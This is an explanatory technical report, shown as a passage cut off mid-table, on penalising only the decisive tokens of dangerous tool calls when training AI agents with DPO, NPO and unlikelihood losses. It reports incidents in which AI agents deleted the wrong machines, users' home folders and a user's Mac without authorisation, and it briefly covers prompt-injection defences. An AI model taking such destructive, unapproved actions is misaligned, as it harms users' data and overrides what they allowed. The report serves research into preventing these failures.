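# Penalising only the dangerous arguments of a tool call when training AI agents

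## Tool calls, dangerous examples and negative losses

A language model agent is a language model connected to software that carries out actions such as reading files, running commands and sending email. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that repeatedly reasons, calls a tool, reads the response and decides whether to continue. Developers train such models partly by raising the probability of good tool calls and partly by lowering the probability of bad ones.

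A dangerous tool call can share most of its text with a safe one, which makes it hard to lower the probability of the dangerous call alone. For example, a command that deletes the wrong folder is nearly identical to one that deletes the right folder, so penalising the whole command may make the model less likely to delete anything. One possible remedy is to penalise only the few pieces of text that make the call dangerous.

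### A call as a string of tokens

A *tool call* is text in a fixed format, naming a tool and its arguments, that software executes. Many systems use JSON, a common notation for structured data. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) train small models to write each call as a JSON object between two markers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a tool call as an action, in the reinforcement learning sense, whose result becomes part of the model's next observation. The model produces only text, and any deletion happens when a program parses that text and runs it. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAP* that a person still has to act on a harmful answer, while a harmful call takes effect at once and often cannot be undone.

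Suppose a user asks an agent to clear the build folder of a web application. The folder holds compiled files that the developers can regenerate in a minute. The agent should emit

`delete_path(path="/srv/app/build", recursive=true)`

and the catastrophic call is

`delete_path(path="/srv/app/data", recursive=true)`

where the data folder holds the only copy of the customers' records.

A model generates either call from left to right in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Tokenizers differ, but a plausible division of the safe call has fourteen pieces: `delete`, `_path`, `(`, `path`, `="`, `/`, `srv`, `/app`, `/`, `build`, `",`, ` recursive`, `=true`, `)`. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software draws one. Viewed this way, as a probability distribution over next tokens, the model is a *policy*,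 written $\pi$. For a context $x$ (the instructions, the request and everything that has happened since) and a call $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the call is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. Training code uses the logarithm because sums are easier to handle than products of many small numbers.

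Write $y^+$ for the safe call and $y^-$ for the dangerous one. Their first nine tokens are the same and follow the same context, so those nine probabilities are the same too. Let $c$ stand for the context plus the nine tokens, and $s$ for the four tokens that close the call. Dividing one product by the other leaves

$$\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi(y^+ \mid x)} = \frac{\pi(\texttt{data} \mid c)}{\pi(\texttt{build} \mid c)} \times \frac{\pi(s \mid c, \texttt{data})}{\pi(s \mid c, \texttt{build})}.$$

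If the closing tokens are about equally likely after either folder name, the second fraction is close to 1, and nearly all of the difference in probability between the routine cleanup and the disastrous one comes from the tenth token. For an invented example that will be useful later, suppose `build` has probability 0.98 at that position, `data` has probability 0.0001, and the other thirteen probabilities multiply to 0.9 in both calls. The safe call then has probability of about 0.88 and the dangerous one 0.00009.

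The *decisive tokens* of a dangerous call are the tokens that, if changed, would make it safe in the same context. The *shared tokens* are those it has in common with its safe counterpart. In this example, `data` is the only decisive token, though many real calls are less clear-cut. The definition specifies the same context because the identical call would have been correct if the user had asked the agent to wipe the data folder.

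In a second example, an office assistant has to send a payroll file to the accounts department. The correct call is `send_email(to="accounts@firm.example", attachment="payroll.xlsx")`, and the harmful version sends the file to `allstaff@firm.example` instead. Kovalenko and Redchych classify tools by their effects on the world. They class sending email as "destructive", along with deletion, because the sender cannot take back a message that the recipients have read. The class applies to the tool as a whole, so the correct and harmful emails carry the same label, as do the two deletions. A rule such as "confirm before any destructive call" therefore covers all four calls. Kovalenko and Redchych also declare which resources each call reads and writes, based on its arguments, and only this declaration would distinguish the correct call from the harmful one in each pair.

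### Wrong targets in practice

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a case from the company's internal use. A user had authorised the agent to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the published summary. When the agent could not find those names where it looked, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected. The damage came from the list of targets, since the user had approved the operation itself.

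The summary comes from an automated monitor, and OpenAI adds that the absolute rate of such behaviour remains low. This is also a less clear-cut example than the build folder. The model put the wrong numbers in the call because it had already decided on a substitution, so part of the fault comes before the arguments.

Agents also make simpler mistakes. In the same month, OpenAI looked into reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company's Codex lead, Thibault Sottiaux, said this happened most often when the model tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that stores the location of a user's home folder, at a temporary directory and deleted `$HOME` instead. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records one user's account, which gives the command as `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, an ordinary deletion command with a whole home directory as its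 argument. An earlier case, from December 2025, is even closer to the running example. Willison (2025) recorded that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which lists three project folders followed by the user's entire home folder, and wiped most of the user's Mac.

Training is only one defence against this. According to Sottiaux's statement, most of the `$HOME` deletions happened with full access enabled and no sandbox to confine the agent to a limited part of the machine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends sandboxes, filters or human approval for any high-risk tool. But companies do train against destructive actions, and OpenAI's measurements show why they need to watch for side effects. Its test for accidental overwriting has one score for leaving the user's data alone and another for also completing the task correctly. A useless model that refused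 to modify any file could do very well on the first score. The largest GPT-5.6 model scored 0.83 on the first, against 0.88 for its predecessor, and both scored 0.44 on the second.

### Why trainers have to supply the dangerous examples

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the good attempts more likely and the bad ones less likely. A call that never appears among the attempts gets no score. With the invented figures above, 1,000 training requests like the build-folder one, with eight attempts at each, would produce an expected 8,000 × 0.00009, or 0.72, deletions of the data folder, and the chance of seeing none would be about 49%. If the probability of a deletion were one in a million, the chance of seeing even one would be below 1%, yet an agent in wide use will meet far more than 8,000 such requests.

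Real rates of harmful tool calls are hard to find. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports "a handful" of cases, which OpenAI described as extremely rare. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, studied agents that operate a computer and concluded that harmful unintended behaviour is "long-tail and difficult to capture from naturally occurring inputs". They therefore built a system that repeatedly rewords harmless instructions based on what the agent does, while keeping them benign and realistic. On operating-system tasks, up to 72.5% of the starting rewordings eventually led to harmful behaviour by Claude 4.5 Haiku. But their definition of harmful behaviour excludes plain mistakes, such as clicking Delete when the agent meant to click Save, so it leaves out many cases where an agent gives the wrong file path.

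Dong and colleagues dealt with rarity differently. In their tasks, a hidden hazard is present in roughly one episode in ten, and acting without checking first then does damage. They included the hazard with probability 0.4 during training and reweighted the results to match the lower rate at deployment. This works because only the hazard is rare. Before training, their three models caused harm in 79% to 92% of the episodes on their benchmark where the hazard was present, so adding more hazards produced many bad attempts to learn from. Adding hazards helps much less with a wrong folder name that a model produces once in ten thousand tries under ordinary conditions.

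The remaining step is to write or collect dangerous calls and show them to the model. They can be taken from incident logs or made by changing an argument in a correct call. Kovalenko and Redchych use rules and program analysis to generate bad actions in 19 classes of mistake, and place each one at the point in the conversation where the good action belongs.

Their results are a reason for some caution about training on bad actions at all. On tasks held out from training, none of the methods that used the bad actions did better than continued training on good examples alone. It is unclear how far this applies to rare mistakes. Many mistakes in their setting are frequent (the untrained model made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends on a single test split), and good examples can displace a frequent mistake directly, but they have much less to displace when a mistake almost never happens.

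### Fine-tuning, the loss mask and the negative loss

*Supervised fine-tuning* is training on good examples. The trainer takes a transcript of an agent doing a task well and adjusts the model to make that text more probable. The transcript also contains text that the model should not learn to write, above all the output of the tools: a directory listing comes from the file system, and a model that learned to produce one itself would be inventing files. Trainers handle this with a *loss mask*, a list of weights with one entry per token. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

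$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A token with $w_t = 1$ counts normally and a token with $w_t = 0$ contributes nothing, though the model still reads it as context for what follows.

The software library that Lyngkhoi and colleagues describe gives tool output a weight of 0, reasoning and prose 1, and tool calls 2, on the ground that a malformed call is worse than imprecise prose. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains agents for safety with reinforcement learning, also masks tool output so that only text written by the model affects the update. Masking is thus routine, but these masks are coarse. They separate the model's text from the environment's, and within a call the library gives the tool name, the path and the closing bracket the same weight.

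The weights in the formula can also be negative. A *negative loss* is any training term that lowers the probability of text the model is shown. The simplest one sets $w_t = -1$, so that reducing the loss reduces the token's probability. For the dangerous deletion, a weight of −1 on all fourteen tokens gives a *whole-sequence penalty*, while a weight of −1 on `data` and 0 on the other thirteen gives a *masked penalty*.

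Flipping the sign of the loss is crude because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing it down long after the call's probability is negligible. Kovalenko and Redchych used two more careful methods, unlikelihood training and negative preference optimisation. The second compares the model with a frozen copy of itself to keep the suppression from becoming excessive.

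### Direct preference optimization

A frozen copy also appears in *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains on pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response to the same context, here $y^+$ and $y^-$. The frozen copy, usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning, is the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Write $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for a call's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. For one pair the loss is

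$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y^+) - \log \rho(y^-)]\big).$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant, often around 0.1, that sets how heavily the loss weighs the comparison with the reference model. Each ratio $\rho$ measures how much a call's probability has changed since training began. The loss falls when the safe call's probability rises relative to the dangerous call's.

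At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the probability of the safe deletion from 0.88 to 0.90 and cuts that of the dangerous one tenfold, from 0.00009 to 0.000009. The first logarithm is now 0.02 and the second is −2.30. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops to 0.58, almost entirely because of the tenfold cut. A cut from one in ten to one in a hundred would have had the same effect, because the loss uses the ratio of each probability to its value under the reference model, which makes it suitable for rare calls. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall while the safe call becomes *less* likely, provided the probability of the dangerous call shrinks by a larger factor.

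DPO in this form does not mask any tokens inside the call. Each $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is a sum over every token, so the brackets and the tool name count the same as the folder name. But the agent needs thirteen of the fourteen tokens in the dangerous deletion every time it clears a build folder. A trainer could keep this form of DPO and choose pairs that differ by one small edit, give the tokens different weights, or drop the pairs and penalise `data` alone. No published study appears to have compared these options with a whole-sequence penalty on catastrophic tool calls. The nearest evidence comes from secure code generation, tool-calling accuracy and reinforcement learning for agents.

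## Which tokens make a call dangerous

The test for decisive tokens is whether changing them would make the call safe. Taken literally, it selects too many tokens. Three one-token edits make `delete_path(path="/srv/app/data", recursive=true)` harmless. Changing `delete` to `list` would only show what is in the folder, but penalising `delete` for that reason would train the model not to delete things. Changing `=true` to `=false` would normally make the deletion fail, because the folder is not empty. Changing `data` to `build` saves the customers' records and clears the build folder, as the user asked.

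Research on tool calls has no standard definition that rules out the first two edits, so this report uses a working one. Let $G(x)$ be the set of calls that are safe in context $x$ and do what the user asked. Let $y^+$ be the call in $G(x)$ that can be reached from the dangerous call $y^-$ with the fewest token replacements, deletions and insertions. The decisive tokens are those in $y^-$ that this edit replaces or deletes. If the edit only inserts text, the decisive token is the one in $y^-$ straight after the insertion, because a model that writes from left to right can only leave something out by writing another token at that point.

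### A wrong word

The simplest case is a substitution, such as `data` instead of `build`. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) gives an example from code security, in which a function creates an encryption key with `bits=1024` when the recommended minimum is 2048. The mask has to cover the wrong value. If the value takes several tokens, the first one that differs from the correct value matters most. For example, if the tokenizer splits `allstaff` into `all` and `staff`, and the correct address was `accounts`, the model has already made the mistake when it generates `all`.

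Wrong values are probably the most common kind of argument error, although the evidence comes from accuracy tests, where a mistake only lowers the score. *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,022 calls to cloud-networking tools, in which the model is given the correct tool and fills in the parameters. In a preliminary audit of seven frontier models, only 2.1% of the failed calls broke the tool's format rules, and the rest were valid calls with wrong values. With three worked examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 34.5% of the calls exactly right, but it scored 78.5% on a measure that gives partial credit for correct fields. If that score is an average over calls, the failed calls alone averaged about 67%, so a typical wrong call had most of its fields right. GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and 80.9% on the same two measures, which gives almost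 the same average for its failed calls.

Some wrong values are guesses. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites evidence that models tend to make up a plausible value when a request leaves out a required one. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), an agent analysing factory data invented 43% of the identifiers it used across 72 tool calls. One invented identifier matched no records, and the agent reported that the station had no defects. In a deletion tool, the same argument would specify what to delete. Older results suggest that a larger model alone would not fix this. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that a wrong parameter *name* cut task success by 15.4 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 6.5 points in the 70-billion one, but that scale helped little with wrong parameter *values*.

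Wrong targets are also prominent in safety tests. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, built 45 desktop tasks in which the instruction is harmless but the state of the computer contains a trap, such as a decoy spreadsheet open in front of the one the user means. They labelled 20 tasks as wrong-target or overly global updates and 11 as destructive overwrites or deletions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the user asked but broke a safety condition in 37.8% of the tasks, and it did worst on the destructive ones. The researchers chose the mix of tasks, so the counts reflect which hazards they thought worth testing, not how often each occurs.

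The overwriting tasks are an awkward case of substitution because whether a file name is dangerous depends on what is already in the folder. In one task, the user asks for a CSV export under the spreadsheet's own name, and a file with that name already exists. The safe agent picks another name, so the file name is the argument that makes the call dangerous, but the same name would be correct in an empty folder. A mask can limit the penalty to the file name, but the training example also has to show the model that the file exists, or the context gives it nothing to learn from.

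### Calls that stop too early

Suppose the agent deletes the whole application instead of its build folder:

`delete_path(path="/srv/app", recursive=true)`

Every token in this call also appears in the safe one. The two calls are identical for the first eight tokens, through `/app`. The safe call then has `/`, and the dangerous call has `",`, which closes the path. The mask has to cover that closing quote. The penalty applies to the probability of a quote after `/srv/app` in this context, though it is uncomfortable to penalise a token that ends every path.

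A missing clause can make a call dangerous in the same way. The SQL statement `DELETE FROM sessions WHERE expired = true;` removes old login sessions from a database, while `DELETE FROM sessions;` removes all of them. The model makes this error by writing a semicolon where ` WHERE` should be, so the mask has to cover the semicolon. A filter can also be too broad. In one OSGuard task, the agent has to clear YouTube pages from a browser history seeded with other pages whose addresses contain "youtube". Filtering on that word alone would delete those pages too.

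A missing flag is harder to pin down. Imagine a tool that copies files from one folder to another, with a `mirror` option that also deletes anything in the target folder that the source folder lacks:

`sync_folders(source="/srv/new", target="/srv/data", mirror=true)`

Suppose the agent's instructions require a preview first, which means adding `dry_run=true`. Named arguments can come in any order, so the model could have added the flag at several points. If $q_i$ is the probability of adding it at the $i$-th of $n$ points, given that it has not appeared yet, the chance of leaving it out altogether is

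$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-q_i).$$

If the model has three chances to add `dry_run` and skips it with probability 0.5 each time, the probability of leaving it out is 0.125. No single token accounts for the omission, but the mask should go on the closing bracket because it ends the last chance to add the argument. Penalising the bracket only makes the model less likely to stop there. It doesn't specifically make `dry_run` more likely to be the next argument, which is a reason to train on the safe call as well.

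An extra argument is much easier to mask. In the Claude Code incident of December 2025, the mask would cover only `~/`, the home folder at the end of the list. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts an older agent's parameter errors into five classes and finds both missing and redundant information among them. None of these studies counts short paths or missing filters separately, and it is unknown how common they are among dangerous calls.

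### Harmful combinations and awkward tokenizers

Sometimes two arguments are harmful only together. In the `sync_folders` call above, `mirror=true` and the target `/srv/data` together delete every customer record that is not in `/srv/new`. Mirroring to an empty backup folder would be fine, and so would syncing to `/srv/data` without mirroring.

The request often settles which argument is wrong. If the user said "copy the new files into the data folder", the target is right and the mask belongs on the flag. If the user just said "sync the new files", changing either argument may give an acceptable call, and the definition above produces a tie. The order of writing offers a way to break it. The probability of the harmful pair is

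$$\pi(\texttt{data},\ \texttt{true}) = \pi(\texttt{data}) \times \pi(\texttt{true} \mid \texttt{data}),$$

leaving out the rest of the context. Lowering the second factor leaves the model free to copy files into the data folder without mirroring. Lowering the first would suppress that harmless call too. So the mask should cover whichever of the two arguments comes last.

Tools whose arguments depend on each other are easy to find. Yu and colleagues graded their benchmark into five levels of difficulty, and all 256 calls at the fourth level contain at least one field that depends on a neighbouring field. For example, one tool requires an identifier for the next network hop only if the hop is of a certain type. But they deliberately wrote many difficult examples, and the dependencies affect whether a call is correct. Nobody seems to have counted the combinations of arguments that make a call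 harmful.

The tokenizer can also change which token is decisive. Suppose the agent should delete `/srv/shard10` and instead deletes `/srv/shard1`. If the tokenizer keeps `10` as one token, the decisive token is `1`, where the safe call has `10`. If it splits numbers into digits, both calls contain the token `1`, and the decisive token is the closing quote after it, where the safe call has `0`. A mask made for one model may therefore be wrong for another, so a trainer has to compute it from the tokens of the model being trained.

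### Comparing the call with a safe one

One way to find decisive tokens automatically is to compare the dangerous call with a safe version. Secure code generation already does this with pairs of safe and vulnerable programs. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* and *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) both use Python's standard `difflib` library to mark whatever is unique to each version. The second paper runs the comparison on the tokens of the model being trained. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) still uses the same training method.

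The algorithm in `difflib` finds the longest run of tokens that two sequences share, then repeats the search to the left and right of that run. In the running example, that run is the first nine tokens, from `delete` to the second `/`. The longest shared run to its right is `",`, ` recursive`, `=true`, `)`. That leaves `build` in the safe call and `data` in the dangerous one, so the mask for the dangerous call is 1 at the tenth token and 0 at the other thirteen.

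The same algorithm fails on the short path. It matches the first eight tokens, the closing quote and everything after it, and reports that the safe call has two additional tokens, `/` and `build`. It marks nothing in the dangerous call, so there is nothing to penalise. *Large Language Models for Code* (2023) addresses this problem for security fixes that only add text, such as a call to a function that removes malicious scripts from a web page. It marks individual characters in the secure program but whole lines in the insecure one. This is reasonable for a program of many lines, but a tool call often fits on one line, and marking that line amounts to a whole-sequence penalty.

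A simpler fix for tool calls is to mark the first token where the dangerous call differs from the safe one, even if that token appears later in the safe call. This marks `data` in the running example, the closing quote in the short path, and the semicolon in the unfiltered deletion.

Comparison can also mark far too much. Suppose the dangerous call has its arguments in the other order:

`delete_path(recursive=true, path="/srv/app/data")`

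The software treats the two orders the same way, but with a plausible tokenizer `difflib` now marks six of the fourteen tokens, including `recursive` and `=true`. The repair does no better here, because the first differing token is the harmless `recursive`.

Unrelated improvements cause the same problem. In one example from *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, the insecure program fetches a web page using an outdated encryption protocol, with certificate checks turned off. The secure version fixes both flaws and also adds a time limit and error handling. A text diff marks all of these changes as relevant to security, even though the prompt that produced the pair specified minimal changes. On average, the masks in that dataset cover 15.6% of the tokens in the insecure programs and 26.1% in the secure ones. The average in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* is about 9%, after much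 stricter filtering. Its pipeline started with more than 145 million code changes from GitHub, discarded any that touched too many lines or files, checked the code before and after each change with a security analyser, and kept 465 usable examples. Clean pairs are easier to make for tool calls, because a trainer can edit a single argument.

Some dangerous calls have no close safe counterpart. One OSGuard task asks the agent to set the permissions of all regular files under a folder to 644. The obvious shortcut, `chmod -R 644 .`, also changes the folders, which can lock users out of them. A safe command is `find . -type f -exec chmod 644 {} +`. The two commands have little in common and differ from the first word. Penalising `chmod` would be a poor way to teach the agent to leave the folders' permissions unchanged, so a mask of a few tokens does not suit this case.

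### Using the tool's schema

A tool's *schema* lists its arguments and their types. A developer can also label each argument in the schema with the kind of risk it carries, which lets a trainer find the risky part of a call without a safe version to compare it with. Researchers have developed such labels mainly to check calls at run time, as a defence against *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads.

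In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) call an argument authority-bearing if changing its value can change who or what the call reaches, or whose authority it uses. This is a counterfactual test like the one for decisive tokens, but it applies to an argument in general rather than to one particular value. For an email tool, they class the recipient and attachment as authority-bearing and the subject and body as content. For a file-writing tool, the path is authority-bearing and the text is content.

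Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, use six roles: target, credential, command, selector, control and content. In their system, a detector scores how strongly untrusted text appears to have influenced each field, and only fields below a certain threshold pass. Each role has its own threshold, which the researchers set with labelled examples. For a role with $n$ examples and a permitted violation rate $\alpha$, they choose the highest threshold at which

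$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $k$ is the number of harmful fields that would get through. Even with $k = 0$, a role with five examples cannot support a limit below 1/6, or 16.7%. Credentials were so rare in their data that the researchers had to pool them with targets and commands.

Their argument for separate thresholds is also relevant to training. Only about 12% of the fields in their data were targets, so a system that keeps the average violation rate over all fields at 1% could have a rate of about 8% (1%/0.12) among targets. In one test, a single threshold kept the overall rate to 2.9% while letting through every target field that an attacker had altered. A trainer who watches only the average accuracy over fields or tokens could miss a failure in the path field for the same reason. But with separate thresholds, the system blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields, compared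 with 16.4% with a single threshold.

In the running example, the schema would label `path` as a target and `recursive` as a control. A mask over the path covers `/`, `srv`, `/app`, `/` and `data`. The schema doesn't specify which folder the user meant, so four of the five masked tokens are also in the safe call. The schema does handle reordered arguments well, and it handles short paths if the mask includes the closing quote.

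Someone has to label the arguments accurately. When Ameur and colleagues inferred the roles of 150 arguments from outside tools, using argument names and context, they missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones. In training, each miss would leave a dangerous argument unpenalised. Arguments that look safe can also cause harm. Ameur and colleagues' system let through 24 of 200 test attacks, and all 24 had changed content such as the subject of an email or the text of a file.

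Schemas are least useful for tools that take one long string. An agent that runs shell commands may have a single argument, `command`, in which case a mask over the risky argument covers the entire command. SQL tools have the same problem. Ameur and colleagues had to parse each query into a syntax tree to judge it, and without those checks 24 of their 34 query attacks got through. Schemas also rarely help with harmful combinations of arguments, because public schemas seldom specify dependencies between fields in machine-readable form, as Yu and colleagues note.

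The table shows what each method marks in the dangerous call, with `difflib` as it stands and without any parsing of SQL.

| Dangerous call | Decisive token | Text difference marks | Schema marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| `data` instead of `build` | `data` | `data` | The whole path |
| `/srv/app` instead of `/srv/app/build` | The closing quote | Nothing | The path, and the quote if the mask includes it |
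| SQL deletion without `WHERE` | The semicolon | Nothing | The whole query |
| Missing `dry_run=true` | The closing bracket | Nothing | The target, and `mirror` if its label is high-risk, but not the bracket |
| `mirror=true` with a live target folder | `=true`, if it comes last | Whichever argument the safe call changes | The target, and the flag if its label is high-risk |

The two methods make different mistakes, so combining them makes sense. A trainer could parse both calls, match their arguments by name and ignore any argument with a low-risk label. For each remaining pair, the mask would cover the first token where the dangerous value differs from the safe one, counting the closing quote as part of the value. If a required flag is missing, the mask would cover the closing bracket. This gives the right answer in the first four rows of the table, and in the fifth if the safe call changes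 the second argument. It would still fail on the `chmod` command, and there appears to be no published test of it on tool calls.

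## What a penalty on the whole call does to each token

A mask protects the shared tokens only if a penalty on the whole sequence would have lowered their probability. How much it would have done so depends on the loss, and the results for two common losses are almost opposite.

### From a loss to a push

At each position, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called *logits*, written $z$, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

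$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Training changes the logits in the direction that reduces the loss, and the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit determines how strongly training changes it. We assume for now that training can change each logit separately.

Let $p$ be the probability of the penalised token. The simplest negative loss is $\log p$, the flipped sign from the first section, here called the log penalty. Its derivatives are

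$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_y} = 1-p, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_v} = -p_v \quad (v \neq y),$$

where $y$ is the penalised token and $v$ any other. Reducing this loss lowers the penalised token's own logit with strength $1-p$ and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. The rises also add up to $1-p$, so the total movement is $2(1-p)$, as *GAW-PO* (2026) derives for preferred tokens, where the signs are reversed.

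*Unlikelihood training* uses $-\log(1-p)$ instead. Since $\partial p / \partial z_y = p(1-p)$, the push on the token's own logit is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p.$$

The log penalty therefore barely touches a token that the model is sure of, while unlikelihood pushes hardest on exactly those tokens.

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) aimed to stop language models from repeating themselves. When the paper's model always chose its most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. The repeated tokens had too much probability, so a loss that concentrates on likely tokens suited the problem well. The token-level penalty also exempted the correct next token, even if it had appeared before. A whole-sequence penalty on a dangerous tool call has no such exemption, and most of the tokens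 it penalises are correct.

### A worked call

The table uses an invented call with 20 shared tokens, each with probability 0.99, and one decisive token with probability 0.02. It adds up the pushes on the tokens' own logits. It also includes the same call with the decisive token at probability 0.000001, and a third loss that penalises $p$ itself.

| Loss | Push on the token's own logit | 20 shared tokens, total | Decisive token at 0.02 | Decisive token at 0.000001 |
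|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p$ | $1-p$ | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.999999 |
| $-\log(1-p)$ | $p$ | 19.8 | 0.02 | 0.000001 |
| $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | 0.198 | 0.0196 | 0.000001 |

When the decisive token has probability 0.02, masking the shared tokens removes 17% of the total push under the log penalty and 99.9% under unlikelihood. So a trainer who compares masked and unmasked penalties could find a small or large benefit, depending on the loss.

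Suppose one training step moves every logit by its full push, and a single alternative holds the rest of the probability at each position. The probability of producing all 20 shared tokens starts at 0.818. The log penalty lowers it to 0.815, and unlikelihood lowers it to 0.24. The decisive token's probability falls from 0.02 to 0.003 under the log penalty, but only to 0.019 under unlikelihood. Real training steps are much smaller, but the imbalance is the same, so unlikelihood on the whole call mostly teaches the model not to use the tool.

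A mask fixes this imbalance, but it doesn't make unlikelihood effective against rare tokens. If the decisive token has a probability of one in a million, the unlikelihood penalty would take about 500,000 steps of this size to halve it, while the log penalty would take less than one. This difference matters because the trainer supplies dangerous examples when the model almost never produces them. A masked unlikelihood penalty is better suited to mistakes the model makes fairly often.

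Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, analysed the loss in the last row. They argue that the factor $1-p$ protects ordinary language inside wrong answers, because the model gives those tokens a probability near 1. This is true of each shared token, but the 20 shared tokens together still get ten times the push that the decisive token gets. The factor $p$ also means that a decisive token gets almost no push when the model gives it a low probability.

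### A penalty with no floor

The log penalty has the right emphasis for a rare mistake, but it has no lower limit. Its push approaches 1 as $p$ approaches zero, so a token that has already become a thousand times less likely is still pushed down as hard as it was at the start.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied the consequences in *unlearning*, where a trainer tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. The researchers used a benchmark of facts about 200 fictitious authors and tried to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget some of them while remembering the rest. Minimising $\log p$ on the unwanted answers soon made the model produce gibberish. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, the log penalty gave its best result at the sixth training step, after which results rapidly got worse. The experiments penalised whole answers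 about invented people, not tool calls, but the log penalty pushes without limit in both cases.

Their alternative was *negative preference optimization* (NPO). For a dangerous call $y^-$, let $r = \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$, the call's current probability as a fraction of its probability under the reference model. The loss and the resulting weight on the log penalty are

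$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+r^\beta\right), \qquad W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}.$$

At the start $r = 1$, so $W = 1$ and NPO has the same gradient as the log penalty. As $r$ falls, so does $W$. Zhang and colleagues proved, in a simplified model, that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under the log penalty, but only logarithmically under NPO. Like DPO, NPO uses a ratio, which keeps the loss effective on rare calls.

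DPO has a similar brake. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives its push on each logit, which is the ordinary log-probability gradient multiplied by

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO loss. Every token in both calls shares this factor. It begins at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the safe call pulls ahead of the dangerous one.

How soon NPO's weight and DPO's factor shrink the update depends on $\beta$. NPO's weight falls to half its initial value when $r^\beta = 1/3$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this requires the dangerous call to become $3^{10}$, or 59,049, times less likely. DPO's factor halves when the ratio between the two calls has changed by the same amount. With $\beta = 1$, a threefold change is enough for either method. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, finds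 that DPO's factor often reduces the update too little when the rejected response is already very unlikely.

Neither brake changes the balance between tokens, because each multiplies the push on every token in the dangerous call by the same factor. The shared tokens still get 0.2 of push for every 0.98 on the decisive one. Making `delete` ten times less likely reduces the NPO loss exactly as much as making `data` ten times less likely. In DPO, the safe call's upward push can cancel much of the downward push on the shared tokens, but NPO has no safe call to provide this.

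DPO's factor also slows the rise in the safe call's probability. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, consider this a weakness when training models to refuse harmful requests. They train on the two responses separately, using ordinary fine-tuning to make the safe one more likely and NPO to make the harmful one less likely. They also fine-tune on harmless requests to preserve general ability.

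### Where the freed probability goes

Lowering one token's probability has to raise another's. Under the log penalty, each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that more likely alternatives also gain more under negative updates in reinforcement learning.

Some alternatives can lose probability even though their logits rise. Suppose the position after `/srv/app/` has just three options: `build` at 0.98, `dist` (another folder of compiled files) at 0.0199, and `data` at 0.0001. One full step of the log penalty on `data` has this effect:

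| Token | Logit change | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `build` | +0.98 | 0.98 | 0.992 |
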